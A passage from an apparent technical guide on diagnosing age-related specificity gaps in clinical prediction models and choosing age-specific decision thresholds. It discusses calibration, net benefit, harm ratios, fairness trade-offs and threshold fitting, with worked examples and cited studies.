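| Score | Whether the same score carries the same risk at every age | Gap disappears |

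Matching on the outcome cannot change a gap in specificity, because it gives every healthy person the same weight. It is useful for accuracy and positive predictive value, which depend directly on prevalence.

The model can still be at fault when matching on findings removes the gap. Suppose a model that does not use age performs badly on anyone with scarred lungs, and scarring is common in old age. Matching gives the weighted population just as many scarred lungs, so the model performs equally badly on it and the gap disappears. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) also distinguishes between a group concentrated among cases where the model errs for everyone and a model that errs differently for similar people. Older patients receive worse predictions in both cases, but the two problems need different fixes.

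Matching on the score can miss a faulty model. A model that scored every older patient 50%, whatever their findings, would be perfectly calibrated in that band. It would flag all of them, so its specificity would be zero, and matching on the score would account for the entire gap. The first check would detect the fault, because the model's AUROC in the band would be 0.5.

Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparisons cannot distinguish poor fit from differences that would remain with the best possible model. They also warn that biased sampling can invalidate the results unless the evaluator knows how the selection worked, so the check on prevalence comes first. In their tests on US census data, one small group remained miscalibrated even when the model used group membership as an input. Training a separate model for each group reduced the problem, possibly because the small group had too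 few people to influence a shared model.

### Ranking against patients of other ages

AUROC within a band compares older patients only with each other, but a common threshold applies to patients of all ages. In the running example, the model scores a person with the condition above a person without it 86% of the time when both are in the same age group. When they are in different age groups, the figure is 98% if the older person has the condition and 51%, about chance, if the younger person does.

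Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, propose reporting these cross-group figures for models that predict when an event will happen. They tested three stroke models on Black and White participants. The standard model ranked people about equally well within each group, at 0.72 for Black and 0.75 for White participants. In pairs with one Black and one White participant, it ranked the two correctly 83% of the time when the Black participant had the earlier stroke and 62% when the White participant did. They show mathematically that raising one group's scores improves one cross-group figure and worsens the other, while the figures within each group stay the same.

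Five age bands would produce 25 such figures. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, reduce them to one per group, the group-level AUROC, which uses every pair with at least one member from the group. They applied it to PREVENT, an American equation for heart disease risk. For people with public insurance, the group-level AUROC was higher than the within-group AUROC (0.83 against 0.68), but it was lower (0.63 against 0.68) when they used the version that accounts for when events happen.

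The group-level figure is a poor way to detect a specificity collapse. In the running example, it is 0.93 for older patients and 0.89 for younger ones, so the group with the collapse looks better. About 85% of the pairs behind the 0.93 match an ill older person with a healthy younger one, and the model tells these apart easily. The separate figure for healthy older people against ill younger ones (51%) shows the problem directly, but it does not show that the model is wrong, because the scores in this example are calibrated.

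Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, gives another reason why two bands' AUROCs are not directly comparable. AUROC averages a model's performance over all possible thresholds, with more weight on those where the group has many scores. The weighting therefore differs between bands with different scores, and neither average need reflect performance at the threshold in use. Baranovski recommends comparing groups at that threshold with the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), which is 0.55 for the younger patients in the running example and 0.22 for the older ones. The index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, so it does not settle which operating point is better for patients.

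In the EMBED results, AUROC tended to rise with age, yet sensitivity fell and was significantly lower at 80 and over than under 50. The threshold was so strict that specificity exceeded 99% in every age band, so most of the curve that AUROC summarises was irrelevant. Giving women of 80 and over their own, lower threshold raised their sensitivity by 4.7 percentage points and lowered specificity by 0.4 points, but sensitivity remained well below the overall average of 68%. In 1,000 images from women of that age, the change would find about two more positive images and add about four false alarms. A still lower threshold would find more positives, but with more false alarms for each additional one.

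### When there is more than one cause

Several causes can affect the same age band at once, so a procedure that must name only one can mislead. Roy and colleagues built an automatic diagnosis into their audit tool and tested it on simulated data. The diagnosis was correct in all 144 cases with at most one problem. In the 48 runs with both a model fault and faulty disease labels, it identified only the model fault in 21 and only the label fault in 27.

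Label errors are especially worth checking for in older age bands. If many older people have the condition without a diagnosis, the records label them as healthy, and each one the classifier correctly flags counts as a false positive, which lowers the measured specificity.

The table lists what each combination of findings suggests. If an age band matches more than one row, the evaluator should deal with the test data first, then the model, then the scores, then the threshold, and measure specificity again after each step.

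| Finding in the band | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence is much higher than in the intended setting | Researchers oversampled ill people | Correct for the sampling or collect representative data, then repeat the calibration check |
| A review of records finds many undiagnosed cases among flagged "healthy" people | Faulty labels | Confirm the diagnosis in a random sample of the band, including people the classifier cleared |
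| AUROC is lower, and a new model for the band does better | Poor fit, often from too little training data | Retrain with more patients of that age, or use a separate model |
| AUROC is lower, and a new model does no better | The inputs contain too little information at that age | Add inputs, or use another test for that band |
| AUROC is similar, and scores are too high or too flat | Miscalibration | Recalibrate within the band, which should raise specificity |
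| AUROC is similar, and scores are too low | Miscalibration in the other direction | Recalibrate, but expect specificity to fall further |
| AUROC is similar, scores are calibrated and the prevalence is real | The condition is common in the band | Recalibration will not help, so decide whether the band needs its own threshold |
| The gap disappears after matching on findings | The band has more patients of a kind that the model handles the same way at every age | Check whether the model predicts badly for those patients, and if so improve it for all ages |

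## Deciding whether thresholds should differ by age

If an evaluator completes the checks and finds nothing to repair, as in the running example, the older patients' low specificity is a defect only if another threshold would serve them better. That depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed case.

### The harm ratio behind a threshold

As with ADNEX, a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine false alarms for each detected case, because among ten patients who each score 10% on a calibrated model, on average one has the condition and nine do not. If a detected case is worth exactly nine false alarms, 10% is the best threshold. In general, the best threshold t satisfies:

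t / (1 − t) = harm of one false alarm / benefit of one detected case

This quantity is the *harm ratio*. It is 1/9 at a threshold of 10%, 1/4 at 20% and 1 at 50%.

In an example from *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a healthy person has 100 quality-of-life points if left alone and 96 after an unnecessary intervention, so a false alarm lowers quality of life by 4 points. An ill person has 34 points if the model misses the disease and 94 after treatment, so detection gains 60. The harm ratio is 4/60, so the best threshold is 4/(4 + 60), or 6.25%.

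Many thresholds do not come from a judgement of this kind. *Dynamic Prediction of Emergency Department Admissions Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit. Its threshold of 34.9% was chosen to maximise F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. Using this threshold treats one correct prediction of admission as worth slightly less than two false alarms, whether or not doctors would agree. The hospital admitted 56% of patients aged 65 and over and 31% of younger ones, and AUROC was 0.81 in both groups. If the scores are calibrated in each group, the log-odds formulas predict a specificity of about 47% for the older patients and 78% for the younger ones. Anyone judging whether this gap is unfair should first ask whether 34.9% was a sensible threshold at any age.

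### Net benefit for the older patients

In the running example, a 50% threshold would give the older patients the same error rates as the younger group. Among the 1,000 older patients, it would avoid 268 false alarms but miss 106 more cases, or about 2.5 false alarms avoided for each extra missed case. A clinic willing to accept nine false alarms to detect one more case would be worse off with this threshold.

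Net benefit expresses the same comparison as one number:

net benefit = true positives − harm ratio × false positives

With a harm ratio of 1/9, the common threshold gives the 1,000 older patients a net benefit of 493 − 381/9, or 451, measured in detected cases. Flagging everyone gives 444 and the 50% threshold gives 374, so the common threshold is the best of the three at this harm ratio.

Among older patients, the classifier's net benefit is only about 6 per 1,000 higher than that of examining everyone without it. Among younger patients, flagging everyone has a net benefit of zero, and the classifier raises this to 55. More informative inputs would help the older group more than a new threshold would. For that group, a model with an AUROC of 0.96 would have a net benefit of about 470 at the same 10% threshold.

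*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* gives a quick way to check whether a tool is worth using in a group. A tool beats flagging no one if the share of flagged people who are ill is above the threshold, and it beats flagging everyone if the share of cleared people who are ill is below it. Among the older patients these shares are 56% and just under 6%, so the classifier passes both checks at a 10% threshold.

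### The case for one threshold on calibrated risk

If a model is calibrated at both ages, a 45-year-old woman and an 85-year-old woman who both score 12% each have a 12% chance of having the condition. If an examination would help and harm them equally, there is no reason to examine one and not the other.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) extend this reasoning in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, arguing that if costs and benefits are the same for everyone, a single threshold on accurate risk estimates gives the best expected result for every group. Error rates will usually still differ between groups, because they also depend on people whose risk is far from the threshold. Suppose 500 more older people, all healthy and all scoring well below 10%, joined the clinic's list. Specificity in the older group would rise from 24% to 62%, but the same 381 people would receive false alarms.

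Equalising error rates usually means moving away from the best threshold in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with Florida court data on the risk of violent reoffending. If 25% is the best threshold for both Black and white defendants, the least harmful way to equalise their false positive rates uses thresholds of 17% and 31%. In the running example, the least harmful way to equalise both error rates is a threshold of about 7% for younger patients and 41% for older ones. These thresholds produce exactly the same decisions as the model with no access to age, which does worse on both kinds of error.

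In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the argument on insurance records of 5.8 million US patients. Their models estimated the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. The team compared ordinary training with methods that penalise differences between groups or try to improve results for the worst-off group. At the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%, these methods typically gave no group more net benefit than ordinary training. The groups were defined by race, ethnicity, sex and existing illnesses, so the study does not test the argument for age.

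One condition for the argument is that scores are calibrated within each age band, because calibration over all patients is not enough. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows this with an example of 50 men and 50 women. Half of the people score 80% and half score 20%, and both scores are correct on average. But only 40% of the men who score 80% have the condition, while 60% of the women who score 20% do. At a 50% threshold, the men would be better off if the model flagged none of them, and the women if it flagged them all.

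*Designing equitable algorithms* reports that when a diabetes model leaves out race and ethnicity, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening test that would be expected to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients get a test that would be expected to do them more harm than good.

*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues that even calibrated scores can lead to unfair decisions if the threshold is inappropriate or the predictions are needlessly inaccurate.

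Pfohl and colleagues add two requirements. Records of who has the condition must be equally accurate in every group, and the clinic must have room for everyone the threshold flags.

### The case for equal error rates

In the running example, a healthy older person has, through no fault of their own, a 76% chance of a false alarm, compared with 23% for a healthy younger person.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, propose equalised odds, a standard that requires the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every group. A looser version, equal opportunity, requires only equal sensitivity. They argue that these standards shift the burden of poor prediction from the affected group to whoever uses the model, who then has a reason to collect better data on that group. A perfect classifier would meet both standards, so neither discourages accuracy.

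Supporters can also point out that other measures miss these differences. In *Assessing sex-based fairness across patient-level prediction models*, Markus compared how models for dementia and hospital readmission performed in men and women. AUROC and the overall accuracy of the predicted probabilities were similar for both sexes, but the error rates differed.

Concern about underdiagnosis leads to a similar demand, with sensitivity as the most important quantity to equalise. When a model wrongly labels a chest X-ray "No Finding", an ill person may go home untreated, and people with poor access to care may not get a second chance at diagnosis.

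In the running example, however, the model misses 23% of ill younger patients and only 1% of ill older ones. One way to make sensitivity equal is to lower the younger patients' threshold to about 1.2%, which would find 192 more cases and raise 4,341 more false alarms, or about 23 for each additional case. Raising the older patients' threshold would also make sensitivity equal, but the model would miss 106 more cases. Requiring equal sensitivity does not determine which group's threshold should change.

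Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, warn that equality can come from making the better-served group worse off. In their diabetes example, picking 5% of patients at random for a prevention programme narrowed the gap in benefit between Asian and white patients but harmed both groups. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that statistics on scores, outcomes and group membership cannot always distinguish situations that people would judge differently, because different causes can produce identical figures.

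### The case for a minimum specificity

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) found 63 fairness metrics in the literature, only one of which measured clinical usefulness (*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*). They note that some researchers expect performance to vary between groups and would require a minimum acceptable level for each group rather than equal performance. For an older group, that could be a minimum specificity.

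Setting a minimum specificity is the most natural response when specificity collapses in an age group. A needless biopsy or operation is more dangerous for a frail patient, and clinicians may stop paying attention to a flag that appears for nearly everyone. A minimum also offers some protection when nobody is sure how to weigh the harm of a false positive against the harm of a missed case.

Setting a minimum specificity implies a ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm. For the older patients in the running example, a minimum of 50% would require a threshold of about 25%. False alarms would fall from 381 to 250, and missed cases would rise from 7 to 33. Each extra missed case would avoid about five false alarms, so the minimum is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than about five times as harmful as a false alarm. If it is nine times as harmful, net benefit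 falls to 439, lower than for flagging everyone.

Limited clinic capacity is another reason for a minimum, but how strong a reason depends on who shares the clinic. Suppose one clinic serves all ages and can see 2,000 of the 3,406 patients whom the model flags at a 10% threshold. It will find the most cases by taking the patients with the highest scores, which means raising the common threshold to about 21%. Older patients would then fill about 750 of the 2,000 places, although they are a tenth of all patients. Replacing older patients with younger ones who have lower scores would reduce the number of cases found.

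The answer changes if older patients have a separate clinic with 600 places, because the common threshold flags 874 of them. If the clinic sees 600 of those patients regardless of score, it will find about 338 cases. If the threshold for older patients were raised to 38%, the clinic would fill the same 600 places and find about 430 cases.

A clinic may also choose to give some places to a disadvantaged group. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this in a model for lung cancer screening limited to 3% of the population. Across the best available policies, the benefit varied by 4.2 units per 10,000 people for the most deprived fifth, but by only 0.8 for the whole population. One unit is the difference between a healthy person and someone with untreated disease. *Operationalizing Fairness* (2026) proposes a formula that weighs missed cases, workload and differences in sensitivity between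 groups, but it uses the same threshold for everyone in order to comply with discrimination law.

### When the harm ratio changes with age

A clinic can accept the argument for a single standard and still use different thresholds. If a false alarm does more harm at 85 than at 45, or detection brings less benefit, then the risk at which benefit outweighs harm is higher at 85. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this exception, and Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues allow each group its own threshold and treatment effect.

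For a preventive treatment, the threshold follows from three quantities:

threshold = harm of treatment / (relative reduction in risk × harm of the event)

Pfohl and colleagues estimated that statins reduce risk by 27.5%. At that level of effectiveness, a threshold of 7.5% implies that taking the drug does about 2% as much harm as a heart attack or stroke. If the drug were only half as effective in very old patients, their threshold would be 15%. If it also did them twice as much harm, the threshold would be 30%. These changes are hypothetical, and a clinic would need trial evidence and patients' preferences to estimate the real ones.

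The table shows the net benefit of four policies for the 1,000 older patients in the running example, calculated from unrounded counts. Each column uses a different value for a detected case.

| Policy for older patients | Worth 9 false alarms | Worth 4 false alarms | Worth 1 false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | 444 | 375 | 0 |
| 10% threshold | **451** | 398 | 112 |
| 20% threshold | 445 | **405** | 192 |
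| 50% threshold | 374 | 358 | **273** |

If a detected case is worth four false alarms at this age, 20% is the best of these thresholds. It raises specificity from 24% to 43% and misses 17 more cases. The 50% threshold, which would match the younger patients' error rates, is best only if a missed case is no worse than a false alarm.

Older patients may not always need a higher threshold. Other illnesses may reduce what they gain from treatment, but the disease itself may be more dangerous to them if it goes undetected.

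Even when the harm ratio is the same at every age, the size of the benefits and harms may differ. Wang and colleagues add a second group to their example, in which detection gains 45 quality-of-life points instead of 60 and a false alarm loses 3 instead of 4. The best threshold is still 6.25%. Pooled net benefit is slightly higher with the model than when everyone is treated (0.469 compared with 0.467), but average quality of life is slightly lower (91.49 points compared with 91.50). Pooled net benefit can therefore favour the wrong policy, so an evaluator should also report net benefit for each age band. Wang and colleagues also cite a warning from Vickers and colleagues that evidence for different conclusions in different groups should be compelling, because groups often contain little data.

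### Why the goals conflict

No choice of thresholds will satisfy all these positions at once. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an identity that holds in any group at any threshold:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Here p is prevalence and PPV is positive predictive value. The first factor is the number of ill people per healthy person, and the second is the number of false alarms per detected case. For the younger patients in the running example, the formula gives 1/9 × 1,836/696 × 77%, or 23%. For the older patients, it gives 1 × 381/493 × 99%, or 76%. Both match the earlier figures.

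If two groups differ in prevalence, an imperfect classifier cannot have the same sensitivity, false positive rate and positive predictive value in both. With a 50% threshold for older patients, sensitivity and specificity are 77% in both groups, but 77% of flagged older patients are ill, compared with 27% of flagged younger ones. Giving older patients the younger group's sensitivity and positive predictive value would require a false positive rate of 204%, which is impossible.

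Chouldechova used the example of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. In the Florida data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Flagged defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates, so given the difference in overall reoffending, the false positive and false negative rates could not both be equal across races.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result that does not depend on a threshold. They consider three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, the average score of ill people is the same in each group, and the average score of healthy people is the same in each group. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or prevalence is equal across groups. Meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal prevalence.

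In the running example, the scores are calibrated in both groups. But the average score for healthy people is 31% in the older group and 8% in the younger one, and for ill people it is 69% and 32%. No scoring method can avoid this conflict between calibration and equal average scores, though better prediction reduces it.

### Questions for clinicians

The right quantity to compare depends on how clinicians use the tool. Roy and colleagues recommend equalising the share of missed cases for tools that predict hospital readmission. They recommend the same for sepsis warnings, but with a fixed alarm rate. For predicting deaths in hospital, they put calibration within each group first. Before choosing, an evaluator should put these questions to the clinicians who will use the tool, and to patients where possible:

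- **What happens to an older patient after a flag?** A false alarm that leads to a phone call does much less harm than one that leads to a biopsy.
- **How many false alarms would you accept to find one more case in a 45-year-old, and how many in an 85-year-old?** If the answers are the same and the scores are calibrated, they support a common threshold. If they differ, each answer gives a threshold: accepting four false alarms per case means 20%.
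- **What does finding the condition change at each age?** If older patients rarely receive the treatment, detection may bring them little benefit.
- **Who waits longer when the tool raises a false alarm?** The case for a higher threshold in older patients is stronger if they compete for places only with each other.
- **Are the recorded diagnoses as reliable in older patients as in younger ones?** If not, the evaluator should deal with that before changing any threshold.
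- **Would you be willing to examine every older patient without using the tool?** In the running example, a clinician who really accepts nine false alarms per case should be almost as happy with that policy. One who finds it absurd probably has a higher threshold in mind for these patients than 10%.

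## Setting thresholds by age and testing them

If clinicians' answers suggest that one threshold does not suit every age, a clinic can change an age band's operating point in several ways. These differ in the data they need and the problems they can fix.

| Option | When it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate within the band and keep the common threshold | The band's scores are wrong, and the harm ratio is the same at every age | Changes nothing if the scores are already right |
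| Take the band's threshold from its own harm ratio | The scores are calibrated, but a false alarm or a missed case matters more at some ages | Depends on someone's judgement of harm |
| Set the band's threshold to reach a sensitivity, a specificity or the best sum of both | The scores are not probabilities, or the service must meet a fixed requirement | Imprecise in small bands |
| Let the threshold vary smoothly with age | The scores drift steadily with age | Unreliable at ages with few patients |
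| Make age a model input and keep one threshold | The developer can retrain the model | Specificity still falls where the condition is common |
| Declare the tool unvalidated for the band | The band has too few patients to test, or the model ranks them poorly | Those patients get no benefit from the tool |

A threshold taken from a harm ratio depends only on that ratio, so it needs no fitting and a small sample cannot distort it. The evaluator still has to test it.

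### How the target changes the threshold

Many developers search the data for a threshold that meets a target. Different targets lead to very different thresholds for the 1,000 older patients in the running example, half of whom have the condition:

| Rule for the older patients | Threshold | Missed cases | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | 10% | 7 | 381 |
| Four false alarms per detected case | 20% | 24 | 285 |
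| Specificity of 50% | 25% | 33 | 250 |
| Sensitivity of 80% | 47% | 100 | 128 |
| Highest Youden index | 50% | 113 | 113 |

Although the Youden index weights sensitivity and specificity equally, it implies a different harm ratio in each age group when scores are calibrated. Lowering the threshold raises the index as long as the newly flagged patients make up a larger share of the group's ill people than of its healthy people. This is true of patients who score above the group's prevalence, so the index is highest when the threshold equals the prevalence, which is 10% for younger patients and 50% for older ones. Using these thresholds means accepting nine false alarms per case at the cutoff in younger patients but only one in older patients, because the condition is more common in the older group.

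A sensitivity target also follows prevalence. For 80% sensitivity, the threshold is 9% in the younger group and 47% in the older one.

### What it costs to equalise sensitivity

Flores, Meza and colleagues (2026) tested several of these options on the same people in *Explainable Classification Models for Identifying Elevated Gastrointestinal Symptom Burden in Honduran Communities*. They interviewed 1,838 residents of 85 communities, aged 12 to 49, and built a simple statistical model to identify those with at least two of four digestive symptoms, such as heartburn. The model's nine inputs include age and any previous digestive diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.73, and its scores were well calibrated overall.

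Symptoms were less common in adolescents, so using one threshold for all ages gave low sensitivity in this group rather than low specificity. The table shows results at two such thresholds: 47.5%, which gives the highest Youden index over all ages, and 32.6%, which gives 80% sensitivity over all ages. The last two columns show thresholds that aim for 80% sensitivity in each age band.

| Age | People | Prevalence | Sensitivity at 47.5% | Specificity at 47.5% | Sensitivity at 32.6% | Band's own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
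|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 to 17 | 387 | 31.0% | 31.7% | 93.3% | 49% | 24% | 82% |
| 18 to 29 | 655 | 42.6% | 45.5% | 86.7% | 74% | 31% | 80% |
| 30 to 39 | 443 | 54.4% | 63.9% | 67.3% | 90% | 38% | 79% |
| 40 to 49 | 353 | 56.7% | 73.5% | 55.6% | 95% | 43% | 80% |

Recalibrating within each age band did not improve sensitivity for adolescents. Their calibration intercept moved from −0.076 to −0.002, but their sensitivity stayed at 31.7% because their low scores correctly reflected less illness in that group. Choosing the threshold that maximized the Youden index in each band also left adolescent sensitivity at 32%.

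The thresholds set to target 80% sensitivity equalised detection across the age bands, but specificity was only 34.5% to 45.1%. With these thresholds, the model would find about 98 of the 120 adolescents with symptoms, up from 38 at the 47.5% threshold. False alarms among the other 267 adolescents would rise from 18 to at least 147.

Comparing the band thresholds with the 32.6% threshold is more informative, because both find 80% of cases overall. The band thresholds found about 55 more cases among people under 30 and about 55 fewer among those aged 30 or over, and raised about 42 more false alarms. At these thresholds, finding one more case adds about three false alarms among adolescents but only 1.3 among people in their forties. That difference makes sense only if, relative to a false alarm, missing a case in an adolescent is more than twice as harmful as missing one in a 45-year-old.

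The same trade-off appears on a larger scale in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, by Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026). They trained models to identify people who had ever had a heart attack, using data from 442,067 respondents to a US telephone health survey, 5.7% of whom had had one. They used validation data to choose a single threshold for all ages that gave at least 85% sensitivity. In the test data, sensitivity differed by 60 percentage points between the best and worst age bands.

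Separate thresholds for each age band cut the gap to 7 points, but overall specificity fell from 68% to 56% while overall sensitivity stayed at 84%. In a test set of about 88,000 people, this meant roughly 10,400 more false alarms and only about 15 more detected cases. The gap in positive predictive value between age bands also widened, from 2 points to 15. These figures come from one random split of the data, but a second type of model gave nearly the same result.

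Equalising sensitivity between the sexes lowered specificity much less than equalising it across age groups. Separate thresholds for men and women cut the sensitivity gap from 13 points to 1, and specificity fell only from 68% to 66%. Age probably has the larger effect because the prevalence of past heart attacks varies much more with age than with sex.

### Fit, freeze and test

An age-specific threshold is part of the model, so it needs the same separation between fitting and testing. The procedure is:

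1. Write down which bands will have their own threshold, why, and what target or harm ratio it should meet.
2. Fit the thresholds on validation data that the developer did not use to train the model.
3. Freeze the thresholds, including the exact ages at which they change.
4. Apply them to different patients, preferably from a later period or another hospital.
5. Apply the common threshold to the same patients, and compare the two in every band. Report missed cases, false alarms and net benefit, with intervals for the differences.
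6. Keep the common threshold unless the new one does better by the standard set in step 1.

Step 5 has to include the bands whose thresholds did not change, because flagging fewer older patients can free places for younger ones.

When there are too few patients for separate datasets, an evaluator can use nested cross-validation, as Flores and colleagues did. They split the participants into five parts, trained the model and chose the thresholds on four parts, and tested both on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been used for testing. They then repeated the process with four other random splits. This avoids testing a threshold on the people used to choose it, but everyone still comes from the same survey. When they resampled whole communities instead of individuals, the interval around AUROC became roughly twice as wide, so results in a new community could differ more than the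 ordinary intervals suggest.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues froze their models and common thresholds and applied them to 430,755 respondents from the following year's survey. Sensitivity was between 85.5% and 86.2% across ten models, close to the 85% target. They report this test only for the common thresholds, so it does not show whether the age-specific thresholds would have kept sensitivity as close to the target.

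### How imprecise a fitted threshold is

Suppose an age band contains 50 ill patients and the target is 80% sensitivity, so the evaluator sets the threshold at the 40th-highest score among them. A different 50 ill patients would give a different threshold. The Wilson interval around 40 of 50 runs from 67% to 89%, and the threshold's true sensitivity could lie anywhere in roughly that range.

The table repeats this calculation for other numbers of ill patients. The last column shows the matching specificities in the older group of the running example, where a threshold with a true sensitivity of 80% would have a specificity of 74%.

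| Ill patients used to set the threshold | 95% interval for true sensitivity | Matching specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% to 94% | 94% to 47% |
| 50 | 67% to 89% | 86% to 61% |
| 200 | 74% to 85% | 80% to 68% |
| 500 | 76% to 83% | 78% to 70% |

A threshold aimed at a specificity has the same problem with healthy people, who may be scarce in an old band with high prevalence.

A threshold chosen from a very small group can perform badly on new data, as a study of chest X-rays in children shows. In *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points* (2024), Shin, Han and colleagues tested Lunit software that was developed for adults and flags a finding at a score of 15%. They looked for better thresholds on 4,727 X-rays of patients under 19, then tested those thresholds on 2,630 X-rays from the following three months.

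For a collapsed lung in children aged two or under, the best threshold on the first set was 3%. Compared with the standard threshold, it raised sensitivity from 50% to 100% and lowered specificity from 99.8% to 94.3%. On the later X-rays, it raised sensitivity from 40% to 60% and lowered specificity from 99.7% to 96.9%, which is about three more false alarms per 100 X-rays without a collapsed lung. The published percentages imply that only eight X-rays in this age group showed a collapsed lung in the first set and five in the second, so the higher sensitivity on the later X-rays came from detecting one additional case. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging*, a 2026 review, concludes that adjusting the threshold may not be enough for young children with this condition.

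Agarwal, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis*, tested the same product on 958 children aged 2 to 14 and found that the threshold should move in the opposite direction, from 15% up to 44.5%. Specificity rose from 82.3% to 92.4% and sensitivity fell from 87.5% to 80.0%, so the change avoided about 76 false alarms but missed 15 more children with a relevant finding. Both studies chose the threshold with the highest Youden index, but Shin and colleagues set one for each finding, while Agarwal and colleagues set a single threshold for detecting any of seven findings. The best threshold for children therefore depends on what the software has to detect as well as on their age.

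Agarwal and colleagues chose the 44.5% threshold and measured its performance on the same children, so its results on new patients would probably be somewhat worse. A single threshold for all children also leaves a difference in performance between younger and older ones. Specificity at the adult threshold was 74% at ages 2 to 6 and 90% at ages 7 to 14, and AUROC was 0.91 and 0.96, respectively. The researchers suggest that the software may mistake the thymus, a gland that is large in young children, for an enlarged heart. If so, retraining would address the cause better than a new threshold.

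### Using unlabelled scores

Evaluators often have thousands of scores from a clinic but confirmed diagnoses for only a few patients. In *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis*, Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues (2025) used both kinds of data. They estimated sensitivity at each possible threshold from 563 carefully labelled X-rays with many abnormal findings. They then calculated the share of 15,786 routine X-rays that each threshold would flag, which requires no diagnoses. They grouped patients as inpatients and outpatients, but the method would also work for age bands.

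The researchers lowered each threshold until one more percentage point of sensitivity would add more than one percentage point to the share flagged. If both figures came from the same population, this rule would choose the threshold with the highest Youden index. It chooses a different threshold here because they measured sensitivity in one set of patients and the share flagged in another. They describe the result as an upper limit on how sensitive the software should reasonably be.

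To test the thresholds, a radiologist read 200 X-rays from each group. The results for two findings were:

| Finding and group | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of routine X-rays flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, outpatients | Developer's, 0.145 | 46.8% | 98.0% | 10.6% |
| | Fitted, 0.009 | 87.2% | 69.3% | 44.0% |
| Fluid around the lungs, inpatients | Developer's, 0.145 | 76.3% | 88.8% | 40.6% |
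| | Fitted, 0.033 | 93.5% | 66.4% | 59.1% |
| Lung nodules, inpatients | Developer's, 0.089 | 90.9% | 68.3% | 38.7% |
| | Fitted, 0.186 | 90.9% | 82.0% | 22.0% |

Inpatients and outpatients differ in the way that age bands do. Fluid was about twice as common in inpatients (46.5% against 23.5%), and at the developer's threshold the classifier had higher sensitivity and lower specificity for them. Lowering the threshold in both groups found many more cases but raised the number of outpatients flagged more than fourfold.

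In Rudolph and colleagues, the higher nodule threshold avoided false alarms without missing more cases. But only about 11 of the 200 inpatients had a nodule, and the software found 10 of them at both thresholds, so a test with more cases might well show some loss of sensitivity. The method also assumes that ill patients in the labelled set score like those in the clinic, which is risky if the labelled set contains few old people.

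### Shrinking a threshold towards the common value

A small band offers a choice between its own imprecise threshold and a common threshold that may not suit it. Shrinkage, a standard statistical technique, takes a weighted average of the two, giving more weight to the band's own value when the band has more data. It is best to do this in log-odds:

log-odds of the threshold = w × log-odds of the band's own threshold + (1 − w) × log-odds of the common threshold

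w = V / (V + E)

V is the variance of the true thresholds around the common one, and E is the sampling variance of the band's threshold. If the bands truly differ a lot, or the band has many patients, w is close to 1.

In the running example, the common threshold that finds 80% of all cases is about 13%, while the older group's own threshold for 80% sensitivity is 47%. Suppose true thresholds typically lie about one unit of log-odds from the common one, so V is 1. With 50 ill older patients, E is about 0.09, w is 0.92 and the combined threshold is 43%. With 10 such patients, E is about 0.46, w is 0.69 and the combined threshold is 34%.

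The true sensitivities at those thresholds would be 83% and 89%, above the 80% target. This is an intended tradeoff of shrinkage, which protects the band from an extreme threshold based on a few unusual patients. The evaluator should fix V, or a rule for estimating it from all the bands, before looking at the test data.

### The jump at the edge of a band

If a clinic uses a 10% threshold for patients under 65 and 20% from 65 onwards, a woman who scores 15% is flagged the day before her 65th birthday and cleared the day after, although her risk has not fallen. Guidelines for NT-proBNP, a blood marker for heart failure, have the same problem. They treat heart failure as likely above 450 pg/mL under the age of 50, above 900 from 50 to 75, and above 1,800 over 75. A patient with a level of 1,500 is above the cut-off at 75 and below it at 76.

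A threshold that changes gradually with age avoids sudden jumps between age groups. If clinicians accept nine false alarms per detected case at age 60 and four at age 80, the thresholds are 10% and 20%. Interpolating linearly in log-odds gives 14% at age 70, or six false alarms per detected case. Continuing the line would give about 31% at age 95, where the clinic may have almost no data. It is safer to hold the threshold constant beyond the oldest age with enough patients to test it.

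### D-dimer, the best-tested precedent

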